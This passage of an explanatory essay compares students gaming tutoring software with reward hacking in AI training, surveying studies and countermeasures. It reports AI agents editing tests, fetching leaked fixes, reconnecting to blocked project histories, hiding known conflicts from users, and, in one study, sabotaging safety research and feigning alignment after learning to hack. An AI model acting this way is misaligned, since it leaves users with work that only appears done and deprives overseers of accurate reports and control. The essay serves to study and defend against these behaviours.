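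The evidence for that account is weak. The paper counts reading a hint aloud as processing information, and students who abuse hints have more hints to read, so part of the difference may come from the definitions. Reading hints aloud could also explain the longer speech. The planning result is especially uncertain. The paper reports that the odds of planning in a gaming clip were 0.55 times those in other clips, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55, which is implausibly narrow for 117 clips. A rough calculation from the percentages, ignoring differences between students, gives an interval of about 0.3 to 1.8, which is compatible with no difference. The result for processing information is better supported, with an interval of about 1.2 to 6.0.

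The ten paid university volunteers may also game for different reasons than a class of 13-year-olds would, and talking aloud to a researcher could change how they work. The study makes it hard to claim that gaming is always mindless, but it cannot show how often students plan their gaming.

### Whether AI models know an exploit is unintended

Students who stop gaming when the teacher is near presumably know that the teacher would object. Older AI systems could not have known that their designers would object. METR gives the example of a boat-racing program that had no general knowledge of what its designers intended. Current language models can describe what a user wants, and several recent studies examined whether they recognize when they depart from it.

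METR asked o3 whether one of its reward-hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be what the user wanted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing games sometimes acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. The paper also found that a model that exploited a game once almost always did so again.

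*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a typical value for each source. This shortcut failed on hidden data from new sources. Across all tasks, agents engaged in reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. In at least 88% of the hacking runs the researchers checked for each of six agents, the agent showed awareness of the problem by naming the shortcut or questioning its method. The seventh agent, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47% of its 34 runs.

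A model can recognize a shortcut without recognizing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually showed awareness of the shortcut, but in 78% of its reward-hacking runs it described the shortcut as a successful strategy. Ambiguous instructions can also make an exploit look acceptable. Ozer and Nti gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when every test passed. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated in most attempts. They recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly reported it to the user in only 27%.

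When Ozer and Nti added a sentence stating that the specification took priority, the models did not cheat in any of 280 new attempts. Some of the models had apparently been resolving a conflict between instructions, badly and without telling the user. But explicit rules do not always work. When Prasad and colleagues warned agents against the kinds of shortcut the researchers had planted, the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60% to 54%.

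Students who game on the hardest steps may also have a parallel in AI. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that appears when a task is going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task. When the researchers weakened the pattern, cheating on one task fell from 97% to 39%, and when they strengthened it on another task, cheating rose from 41% to 87%.

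Students who struggle may turn to gaming for a similar reason, but the two cases are only loosely similar. In a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that ended in cheating. Students' questionnaire answers showed no link between gaming and anxiety. The experiment's results can also be explained without assuming that the model feels frustrated.

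### More optimization, wider gaps

Optimizing harder tends to widen the gap between a proxy and its goal, even without any deliberate exploit. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same spread. On average, half of any high score is then error. When the score rises from 2 to 4, expected quality rises from 1 to 2, and so does the expected error.

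Quality can also fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors in the measure occur. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the measure further can harm the goal. Training that searches for high scores is likely to find any such errors.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues described earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Deng, Huang and colleagues reported a similar collapse in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Within about 50 training steps, the proxy reward was near its ceiling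 of about 0.9. The true reward, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to 0 after two passes through the training problems.

Thinking longer has a weaker effect than training on how often models exploit tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested did so more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and every model had at least one task where the effect reversed.

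The closest equivalent for students would be a stronger incentive to finish problems or raise a score. Two findings suggest that people do not respond to such pressure as simply as a model in training does. The students with performance goals did not game more. METR paid skilled people to score as well as possible on its tasks, but knew of only one case in which a person used the kind of exploit it saw in models. METR also reports that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied the pressure, so neither can rule out an effect.

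Students also lose less from gaming. It wastes their practice time but does not erase what they already know, whereas the model that Deng and colleagues trained stopped solving problems it could solve before.

### Constraining the training itself

AI developers can interfere with learning at a point no teacher can reach. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and Deng and colleagues found that the main direction of these changes shifted much more in a run with reward hacking than in a clean one. They used this to restrict what the model could learn:

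1. They trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded how its parameters changed.
2. They split that change into separate directions, ranked by size, and kept the largest K of them as trusted directions.
3. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each proposed change that lay along the trusted directions.

If G is the table of changes that ordinary training would make to one part of the model, the method uses this instead:

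new G = UΛUᵀG

U holds the trusted directions, Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped, and Λ gives the larger directions more weight. The table shows the resulting true reward.

| Training method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
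| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two existing methods that make training smoother had also fallen to 0 after two passes. Keeping fewer directions suppresses hacking more strongly but further limits how much the model can learn. With five or ten directions, the model avoided hacking for about 200 steps, while with one direction the proxy reward had not reached its ceiling after 400 steps. The result comes from one small model and one kind of loophole, and Deng and colleagues say the method delays reward hacking but does not prevent it.

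The brief clean training resembles a teacher demonstrating a method before students practice it, but the resemblance ends there. A teacher can remove the hint button, but cannot ensure that a student who clicks it learns the algebra without learning the habit of clicking.

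## Blocking the behavior: hint delays, withheld answers and forced help

Tutor designers first responded to gaming by making it harder. They changed the help for every student, including those who never gamed, and did not address why others did. By 2004 several such changes were in use, but Baker and colleagues noted that nobody had conclusively shown their effects.

### The blocks and the exploits they targeted

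The oldest way to block gaming is to give hints in layers. Cognitive Tutors adopted layered hints partly because students had overused a feature that gave them the answer on demand. Students then clicked through the layers, so designers added more restrictions.

| Block | Exploit it targeted | What a student could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Layered hints in place of answers on demand | Asking for the answer at once | Click quickly to the last hint |
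| A two-second delay between hint levels | Clicking too fast to read | Wait without reading |
| No bottom-out hint | Copying the answer | Guess, or ask a classmate |
| Automatic help after more than three errors | Long runs of guesses | Make errors on purpose |
| A minimum time before any help | Asking without trying | Sit idle until the time is up |

A two-second delay between hints adds only six seconds to a sequence of four, and a student who reads each hint will hardly notice it. Removing the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, stops copying, but a student who is still stuck after the other hints may be unable to finish the problem. It also prevents students from studying the answer as a worked example.

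Students may also get the answer from someone else. In the 2004 classroom study, students who gamed more also talked more about the subject with the teacher and classmates (a correlation of 0.37). Baker and colleagues suggested that these students might be using other people as another source of answers, but teachers may also have approached students they saw gaming.

### Murray and VanLehn's experiment

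By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools delayed the bottom-out hint. But in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) said they knew of no research on whether delays reduced help requests or improved learning. They ran an experiment with 60 students who were new to the material in their Calculus Tutor.

The students studied a printed tutorial for about 45 minutes and took a 28-question pre-test. They then solved the same five multi-step problems on the tutor and took an equivalent post-test. Murray and VanLehn randomly assigned 33 students to use the tutor as usual and 27 to a version meant to discourage unnecessary requests. For the second group they took three measures:

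- They asked the students not to request help unless they really needed it.
- They warned them of a "substantial delay" after each request.
- They set the tutor to wait 10 seconds before giving the help.

Both groups also received help they had not asked for. When a student selected an unfinished step or made an error, the tutor offered a hint about half the time, at random. The 10-second delay did not apply to these hints.

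| Result | Discouraged from asking | Not discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of help requests | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Learning gain, all students | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learning gain, students with low pre-test scores | 4.9 points of 28 | 1.8 points of 28 |

The measures cut help requests by two-thirds, a statistically significant difference. The result for weaker students is less certain. Murray and VanLehn looked at the 28 students who scored below the median on the pre-test, 14 in each group, and compared how much of the possible improvement they made. A student who went from 14 to 21 points out of 28, for example, would have made half the possible gain. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

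Murray and VanLehn suspected that stronger students already asked for help only when they needed it, so discouraging help requests changed little for them. Weaker or less motivated students were more likely to keep asking until the tutor gave them the answer, and they had more to gain from stopping.

Across both groups, students who made fewer requests scored higher on the post-test. Pre-test scores alone explained 41% of the variation in post-test scores, and adding the number of requests raised this to 61%. As with gaming in the 2004 study, this correlation does not show that the requests caused the lower scores.

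The experiment was also small, so the lack of an overall difference in learning is weak evidence that the measures had no effect. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that if the requests themselves lowered scores, the discouraged group should have finished about 0.3 standard deviations ahead. A study with 60 students would detect a difference of that size only about a third of the time.

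Murray and VanLehn tested the three measures together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. A student who made 7.4 requests waited about 74 seconds in total, so the polite request or the warning may have mattered more than the wait. Murray and VanLehn also counted all requests for help, not only hint abuse, so some of the requests that students stopped making may have been ones they should have made.

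### Ways around the blocks

Baker and colleagues predicted in 2004 that redesigning tutors to prevent gaming might lead to an arms race, with students finding new exploits as designers closed the old ones. Murray and VanLehn saw a small example a year later, when some students selected a step, canceled it and selected it again until the tutor offered a hint. This avoided the 10-second delay, and because a hint appeared about half the time, it would have taken two tries on average.

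Murray and VanLehn compared this to making frivolous errors in a tutor that gives help after mistakes. For example, if the tutor steps in after more than three errors, a student can get a hint without asking by typing four wrong answers, so a block meant to interrupt guessing ends up rewarding it.

This experiment offers little evidence of an arms race. Murray and VanLehn reported only "a few instances" of selecting and canceling. They thought their measures may have prompted it but did not test this. Later accounts sometimes make the finding sound stronger. For example, Li, Zou and colleagues wrote in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that the delay simply led students to another way of gaming.

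Li and colleagues tried to close two exploits in Kupei, a learning system for Chinese students in grades 4 to 9. Some students entered random answers in one practice set after another until old problems reappeared, then used answers they remembered or looked up in their problem history. Others opened a set to see the questions, quit, found the answers elsewhere and returned within ten minutes to enter them.

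The redesign limited students to 15 problems a day on one topic, followed by a 36-hour wait. Students who answered too quickly and did not reach basic mastery also had to review the material through a video or notes. Before the last practice set, they saw a reminder that it was their last chance that day.

The researchers compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it, using records from 343 students in mathematics and 345 in English. The table shows how often, on average, a student used each exploit.

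| Subject and exploit | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, quitting to find answers | 0.085 | 0.031 | Yes |
| Mathematics, going through sets for answers | 0.040 | 0.032 | No |
| English, quitting to find answers | 0.045 | 0.026 | Yes |
| English, going through sets for answers | 0.166 | 0.132 | No |

Students largely continued to go through set after set, even though the daily limit should have affected those who did this more than anyone else. This exploit had been the more common of the two in English, so total gaming there fell only from 0.211 to 0.157.

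After the change, the average share of correct answers on the first practice set for each topic also rose, from 60 to 66% in mathematics and from 68 to 74% in English. This is weak evidence of learning, since the researchers did not randomly assign students to the new design or give them a separate post-test. Something else that changed between the two periods could explain the rise.

### The cost to other students

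Baker and colleagues also objected that a careless block could hinder students who use help well. They argued that most students do not game, and that even a block limited to students with low pre-test scores would get in the way of many who make good use of hints. They therefore favored changes aimed only at students who game.

Li and colleagues point out that under a model of good help-seeking by Aleven and others, a student who has no idea what to do should ask for help immediately. A tutor that enforces a minimum time before help makes that student wait, while a student who wants only the answer can do something else until the time is up.

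Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, measured the effects of a much stricter block. They analyzed a randomized trial in which 779 students solved algebra problems on ASSISTments in nine half-hour sessions. One group could request three hints per problem, including a bottom-out hint, and submit unlimited answers. The other group could submit only one answer per problem and got no hints or feedback until the end of the problem set.

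Students in the second group could not abuse hints or guess repeatedly, so the researchers could not observe which of them would have. They ran a gaming detector on the first group's logs and measured how gaming related to information collected before the trial, such as test scores and math anxiety. They used that relation to estimate how likely students in the second group would have been to game, which let them compare students who were similarly likely to game under the two conditions.

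| Tendency to game | Effect of immediate help on post-test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of students | +0.18 |
| Second quarter | +0.09 |
| Third quarter | +0.03 |
| Highest quarter | −0.02 |

Students unlikely to game did 0.18 standard deviations worse without immediate help, while those most likely to game did only 0.02 better, a negligible difference. Under the model, there was a 93% probability that immediate help was less useful to students with a stronger tendency to game. The evidence that withholding help benefited them was much weaker.

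Students with a stronger tendency to game did worse even when they could not game in these ways. For each point on the researchers' scale of that tendency, post-test scores were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the group without immediate help and 0.48 lower in the group with it, so about three-quarters of the disadvantage remained. This fits the suggestion in the 2004 study that gaming is largely a symptom of how a student approaches the work. Alternatively, these students may have found another way to avoid the work, since they could enter anything and go on to the next problem.

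The trial weakens the argument that blocks burden a majority of students who never game, because it suggests that nearly everyone games occasionally. The detector flagged fewer than 5% of the 20-second clips from the first group's logs, but it flagged 94% of the students at least once, compared with the 24% whom observers saw gaming in 2004. However, the trial lasted longer than the 2004 lessons, and a detector that classifies more than 200 clips per student will probably flag some students who never gamed.

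Forcing help on students can also reduce how much they learn. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints on demand with hints that appeared whenever a student made an error. In one class period, students aged 12 to 14 worked on two algebra topics, one under each condition, in random order. The 61 who completed both gained 14 percentage points with hints on demand and 4 with automatic hints.

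Even students who often reached the bottom-out hint, who seem the most likely to abuse help, did better when they controlled it. They gained 11 points with hints on demand and lost about 1 with automatic hints. The study did not measure gaming, so some of these students may simply have needed the answers. Razzaq and Heffernan caution that the students were used to asking for hints and had little time to adjust to automatic ones. Each test had only four problems, so the overall difference in gains was about 0.4 of a problem.

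Murray and VanLehn's results suggest a reply to the second objection. A short delay keeps all the help available, is easy to add to a tutor for any subject, and did not measurably harm the stronger students in their experiment. If it helps weak students even a little, it may be worthwhile despite a few new exploits. This argument depends on a difference between two groups of 14 students, but a short delay is easier to justify than withholding help for a whole problem set.

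### Closing exploits in AI training

AI developers use similar blocks when they train coding agents. *MiMo-V2.6*, an October 2026 report from Xiaomi, describes training on real bugs from open-source projects. The agent receives an old version of a project and a description of a bug, and it earns a reward if its repair passes the tests. But the projects' developers have already fixed these bugs, and the fixes are public.

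*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that early in the work, agents went looking for those fixes. One agent, which had to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Another read the change history of a bug report for the web framework Django. These agents resemble the Kupei students who left a practice set to find the answers elsewhere.

Xiaomi combined four measures:

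1. **Corrected examples.** Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model on examples made from its own early exploits. In each one, the model recognized the faulty reasoning, revised it and continued with the actual task.
2. **Environment preparation.** They deleted leftover files that could reveal a solution, removed all project history after the version the agent had to repair, and restricted network access. They also told agents not to retrieve existing solutions.
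3. **Screening.** A separate "hack agent" searched the prepared environments for remaining exploits. The developers closed those it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find one that worked in any environment.
4. **Auditing.** During training, the developers regularly checked records of the agents' work for new shortcuts. On many of the coding tasks, an AI grader also set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had used a leaked answer.

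Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. Like Murray and VanLehn, Xiaomi tested its measures as a package, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. The figure excludes any exploits the grader missed or could not confirm.

Other developers blocked similar shortcuts. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied working code from leftover build files and duplicate folders. The developers then removed those files and folders. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its defenses were in place, agents read the project history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4%. Its developers hid the history while the agent worked and withheld the tests until grading. Vanacore and colleagues studied a similar approach, in which students got no feedback until they had finished.

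### Whether new exploits followed in AI

Xiaomi's hack agent found many exploits that the developers had never seen in training, and repeated checks after each cleanup exposed more. Most of these were probably weaknesses that earlier checks had missed, whereas Baker and colleagues predicted an arms race in which new exploits arise in response to the blocks.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a closer match. The developers removed the links and labels that had led agents to newer versions of a project. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, the website that hosted it, or to download its history with other tools. Similarly, the Calculus Tutor students found a way to get hints without the delay.

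*The Verification Horizon* (2026), also from the Qwen team, measured which exploits still helped agents pass tests after such blocks. Agents searched the project history in 21% of attempts, and 57% of those attempts passed, slightly below the 60% average. In another 4% of attempts, agents retrieved a solution in some other way, and 72% of those passed. The blocks had removed the advantage of searching the project history, but not of finding answers by other means.

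The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized known shortcuts. An AI reviewer examined new attempts at regular intervals, and the team added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three sets of coding tasks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved using a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Solved without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

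The rise in honest solutions matters most because it corresponds to a learning gain in a tutor. Murray and VanLehn greatly reduced help requests without a clear gain in learning. Unlike a training penalty, a hint delay does little to change what a student is trying to do. However, the same monitor that penalized shortcuts also classified solutions as honest, so any exploit it failed to detect would be counted as honest and raise the second row of the table.

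AI developers can also more easily close exploits before anyone uses them. Xiaomi could run its hack agent on every environment repeatedly, while Kupei's designers learned about exploits from the students who used them.

Blocks usually have fewer drawbacks in AI training too. Removing a bottom-out hint can leave a student stuck, but developers can delete a leaked fix without making the intended work harder. They still have to be careful about what else they remove. Xiaomi kept the project history up to the version under repair and the outside software each project needed, so that an agent could still do the work as intended.

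## Warnings to students and activity records that teachers can see

Designers can also leave a tutor's hints and answer boxes unchanged, and either ask students not to misuse them or show teachers what students are doing. Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tried both with about 1,770 students on the mathematics platform ASSISTments in late 2005. They wanted a remedy that students could not get around and that would not withhold help from students who needed it.

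### The rules, the warnings and the timeline

ASSISTments kept a guessing score and a hint score for each student. It added a point to the guessing score for each step on which the student entered three wrong answers in a row, and a point to the hint score for each step on which the student asked for the bottom-out hint. Once the guessing score reached three, the student saw a warning at the next attempt to answer. Once the hint score reached three, the student saw a warning at the next hint request, even if it was only for a first hint. A score fell by one point whenever the student finished a whole problem without adding to it.

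These rules did not take speed into account. Three honest mistakes earned the same point as typing 1, 2 and 3, and a student who studied the bottom-out hint as a worked example earned the same point as one who copied it. The scores also fell slowly, so a student with eight points had to finish six problems cleanly before the warnings stopped.

The rules probably flagged many students who were not gaming. *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Walonoski, 2006), a master's thesis on the same project, reports that 31% of students received a guessing warning and 19% a hint warning. The year before, observers in eight ASSISTments class periods had seen only 5% of students game. The gap is large, although the students were different and the observers must have missed some gaming because they observed each student only about six times.

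The warning was a pop-up message that Walonoski and Heffernan worded to avoid insulting or accusing anyone. The student could close it and carry on. Baker's group instead used an animated character that displayed anger when students gamed.

The second measure was a timeline of the student's actions, which stayed on the screen throughout the session. Each action appeared as a colored point: green for a right answer, yellow for a hint, and red for a wrong answer or a bottom-out hint. Right first attempts were at the top and bottom-out hints at the bottom, and the space between points showed how much time had passed. Systematic guessing produced a long run of red points with an occasional green one. Hint abuse produced a row of yellow points, then a drop to red and a jump to green.

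A teacher walking past could recognize these patterns and ask the student what had happened. Walonoski and Heffernan also hoped that students would behave better because a teacher might look at any moment. They compared this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.

### What students did after a warning

Walonoski and Heffernan checked the logs to see what each student did immediately after a warning.

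| | Hint warning | Guessing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,664 | 2,262 |
| Followed by the same kind of action | 88% (a hint request) | 92% (an attempt) |
| The same, counting only each student's first warning | 71% of 236 | 78% of 375 |

They concluded that students mostly ignored both warnings. That is probably right for many students, but a student's next action is a poor test of whether the student ignored a warning. A student who reads the guessing warning, thinks about the problem and then enters an answer has followed the warning, but the logs show only another attempt. About 45% of the attempts that followed a guessing warning were correct. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, but the published figures don't show how many.

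The hint figure has a similar weakness. Each hint warning came in response to a hint request, but Walonoski's tables show no hint request immediately before any of these warnings. Some of the requests logged afterward may therefore be the original requests, going through once the student closed the warning. In any case, a student who still needed help had good reason to ask again.

First warnings seem to have had more effect. After a first guessing warning, 22% of students asked for a hint next, compared with 8% after guessing warnings in general. Students may have learned to dismiss the messages. Those who took the first one seriously may also have received few others, so most of the later warnings would have gone to the most persistent guessers.

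### The on/off experiment

Walonoski and Heffernan planned to compare four groups: warnings only, timeline only, both, and neither. They could not keep to this plan, partly because teachers asked for the timeline in classes that did not have it. No class received the warnings alone, and 63 of the 74 received both measures.

After a class had used ASSISTments between one and five times, the researchers switched both measures off if they had been on, and on if they had been off. They dropped sessions shorter than 20 minutes, which left 127 students. The outcome was a daily gaming score, the guessing and hint points a student earned per day of use.

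| Group | Students | Daily score before | Daily score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures switched on | 57 | 6.2 | 1.8 | −4.4 (71%) |
| Measures switched off | 70 | 3.6 | 0.8 | −2.8 (78%) |

The score fell in both groups, and it fell proportionally further in the group where the measures were switched off. If the measures had reduced gaming, switching them off should have raised the score, or at least not lowered it.

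Walonoski and Heffernan emphasized the difference in points. Gaming fell by 4.4 points in the group that gained the measures and by 2.8 in the group that lost them, a difference with a p-value of 0.08. But this comparison favored the measures, because the group that lost them started at 3.6 and could not have fallen by 4.4 points even if every student had stopped gaming.

Something other than the measures must have lowered the guessing scores. Over the whole period before the switch, students averaged 6.7 guessing points in one group and 11.6 in the other. Afterward both groups averaged about 0.05, whether the measures were on or off. Different problems or a change in the logging could explain the drop.

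Short sessions probably contributed too. After the switch, most students used ASSISTments on only one more day, for about 30 minutes on average, and a short session gives students few steps on which to earn points. A third group in Walonoski's thesis shows how strong this effect can be. These 18 students had only the timeline at first and later had no intervention. Their daily score fell from 6.7 to 0.1, but most of them used the tutor for less than ten minutes on the later days.

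The hint points support the measures slightly better. Points per day of use fell by about 36% where the measures were turned on and 15% where they were turned off, according to a rough calculation that divides each group's average points by its average days of use. The measures could have reduced hint abuse, but the gap could also come from differences between the groups, since the researchers did not assign students to them at random.

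Walonoski and Heffernan concluded that the combination of warnings and timeline "successfully reduces off-task gaming behavior" compared with using neither measure. They conceded that chance might explain the result. They also suggested that students had learned not to game while the measures were on and kept the habit afterward. This would explain the second group's scores, including why they started lower. The data would look the same if the measures had done nothing and scores had fallen for other reasons. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed some classes that kept the measures throughout and others that never had them.

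The score is also a problem because it came from the same rules that triggered the warnings. A student could lower it without thinking any harder by learning to stop after two wrong answers and click for a hint. An independent measure, such as classroom observation, might have caught this. The rules may also have identified different students than other methods did. When Walonoski applied the rules to the previous year's records, the students with the highest scores were more likely than others to say they liked learning from a computer, whereas Baker and colleagues had found the reverse with their detector.

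The experiment did not measure learning. Its clearest result is that teachers liked the timeline. Of the ten surveyed, nine agreed that it would help them assess their students and eight that it would reduce off-task behavior. The teachers were predicting these effects, but their answers suggest that the timeline may have been more useful to them than to the students it was meant to deter.

### When a teacher is watching

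A warning may work better when a person gives it and stays nearby. Students in a laboratory stopped gaming when told to, while those in class resumed once the teacher left. Baker attributes this difference to the laboratory's artificial setting and motives. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that warnings would look more effective in a laboratory test than they are in class.

Later researchers tried to help teachers monitor the whole class. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses that show the teacher an icon above each student's head. The icons are based on the tutor's analysis of the student's work and flag problems such as hint abuse, rapid attempts or being stuck. The teacher can also call up examples of a student's recent errors, which teachers often used to check the software's diagnosis.

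The researchers tested Lumilo with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. They randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

- The teacher wore no glasses and walked around the room as usual.
- The teacher wore simplified glasses, which could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no analysis.
- The teacher wore the full version.

Students took a test before and after using an equation-solving tutor for two class sessions. Holstein and Aleven report that students learned more when the teacher had the full version.

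The British education magazine Tes reported that students gamed less even when the teacher had only the simplified glasses. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, this happened whether or not the teacher was using them. Holstein told the outlet that the researchers had included the simplified version because just wearing the glasses "might have pretty substantial effects."

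This study is better evidence for Walonoski and Heffernan's Panopticon idea than their own experiment, because the researchers assigned classes at random and included a condition that separated the effect of being watched from the effect of the analysis. But each condition had only about six of the 18 classes. The study also lasted only two sessions, and the effect may fade as students get used to a teacher in unusual glasses. The gain in learning cannot be credited to reduced gaming alone, since teachers with the full version gave more of their time to students who started with weaker skills.

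A teacher can also find out why a student is not working, whereas a pop-up message can only display a reminder to get back to work. In one pilot class, Lumilo flagged a seventh grader as off task. The teacher knew this was unusual for the student, asked what was wrong and learned that the student had just been through a breakup. The teacher then offered the student a day off from math.

IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), a grant record from the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a project to develop and pilot a second version of the glasses, Lumilo 2, by June 2027.

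AI developers also monitor their models, and often include the monitor's output in the reward. Penalizing the behavior a monitor detects can make that behavior harder to see instead of eliminating it.

### Telling a model not to hack

The nearest AI counterpart to a pop-up warning is a prompt instruction that forbids exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study in which models solve arithmetic puzzles, gives two examples. The milder one told the model not to change the file that tested its answer. The stricter one, written partly in capitals, said that any trick to get around the checks would invalidate the solution.

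A warning barely reduced hacking in Prasad and colleagues' data-analysis tasks, while one added sentence ended it in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, possibly because that sentence settled a conflict between two instructions. A message asking a student not to guess is more like Prasad and colleagues' warning, since most students presumably already know that the tutor's designers do not want them to guess.

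The reward may also contradict instructions given during training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an open-source replication of a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The models in the replication consistently learned to hack. In some runs the prompt described the exploits and explicitly asked the models not to use them, but hacking still earned the reward and the models learned it anyway. The ASSISTments warnings had a similar weakness, since a student could close the message and still get the hint, copy the answer and finish the problem.

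### Anthropic's 2025 study

In the original Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else a model learns when it learns to hack. They gave a model information about possible exploits and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those exploits worked. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved badly in ways unrelated to the coding tasks. It sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

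Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means describing reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked, but the wider misbehavior mostly did not follow.

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that pretraining text presumably links reward hacking with bad intentions, so a model that learns to hack against its instructions may also pick up other behavior typical of a bad actor. Hacking does not imply bad intentions when the prompt permits it.

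They tested the remedy on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In some runs they added an inoculation prompt, one version of which included the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They then measured misbehavior in other situations, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation or blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

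They also tried to change the model's attitude to reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses.

| Training | Learned to hack | Misalignment score of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking possible, no remedy | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Hacking possible, with an inoculation prompt | Yes | About the same as for models that never learned to hack |
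| Invented documents first, then hacking possible | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favorably, even when the researchers argued against it. Yet the model ended up more misaligned than with no remedy. A brief statement attached to the task worked better than a large set of documents making a general argument, at least in this model.

The evidence from other models is mixed. In the earlier open-source replication, hacking sometimes led to wider misalignment, but not consistently. Jose and Stastny note that the researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, though a benefit would have been hard to detect because there was little misalignment to prevent.

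### What inoculation prompting can and cannot do

Developers can also use the method to reduce the hacking itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behavior, using prompts that explicitly asked for it. To reduce hacking, for instance, they asked for code that would pass the given tests and fail on anything else. The model learned to connect the behavior with the request and showed less of the behavior without it. The method worked in four settings without much loss of the skills the developers wanted. Prompts that brought out the behavior more strongly before training also reduced it more afterward.

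In *Countdown-Code*, two small Qwen models given an inoculation prompt exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts. When the researchers removed the prompt, the hacking almost disappeared.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could bring back broad misalignment in the trained model, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train them.

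Users can also exploit this, because an inoculation prompt is ordinary English that anyone can type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the prompt with an invented word that the model learned as a single unit, and removed that word before release. In their main tests, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after theirs. Their method failed for two other behaviors, flattery and harassment, and they say it hides the bad behavior rather than deleting it.

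Companies use inoculation prompting despite these limits. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic applied it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### A classroom version

A teacher could copy inoculation prompting by announcing that, for today's lesson, students may get answers out of the tutor however they like, but this would probably achieve little. Inoculation prompting is useful mainly because a model that learns to hack may start to misbehave elsewhere, and the research on tutors gives little reason to think that students who click through hints become dishonest in other ways. A developer may accept free hacking under an inoculation prompt if the model behaves well after release. For students, the main harm is probably the lost practice itself, and permission to game would increase it.

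The permission would also be harder to withdraw from a student than from a model. After training, the developer deletes the prompt and the model no longer earns a reward for hacking, but a student remembers what the teacher allowed and can still finish problems by gaming.

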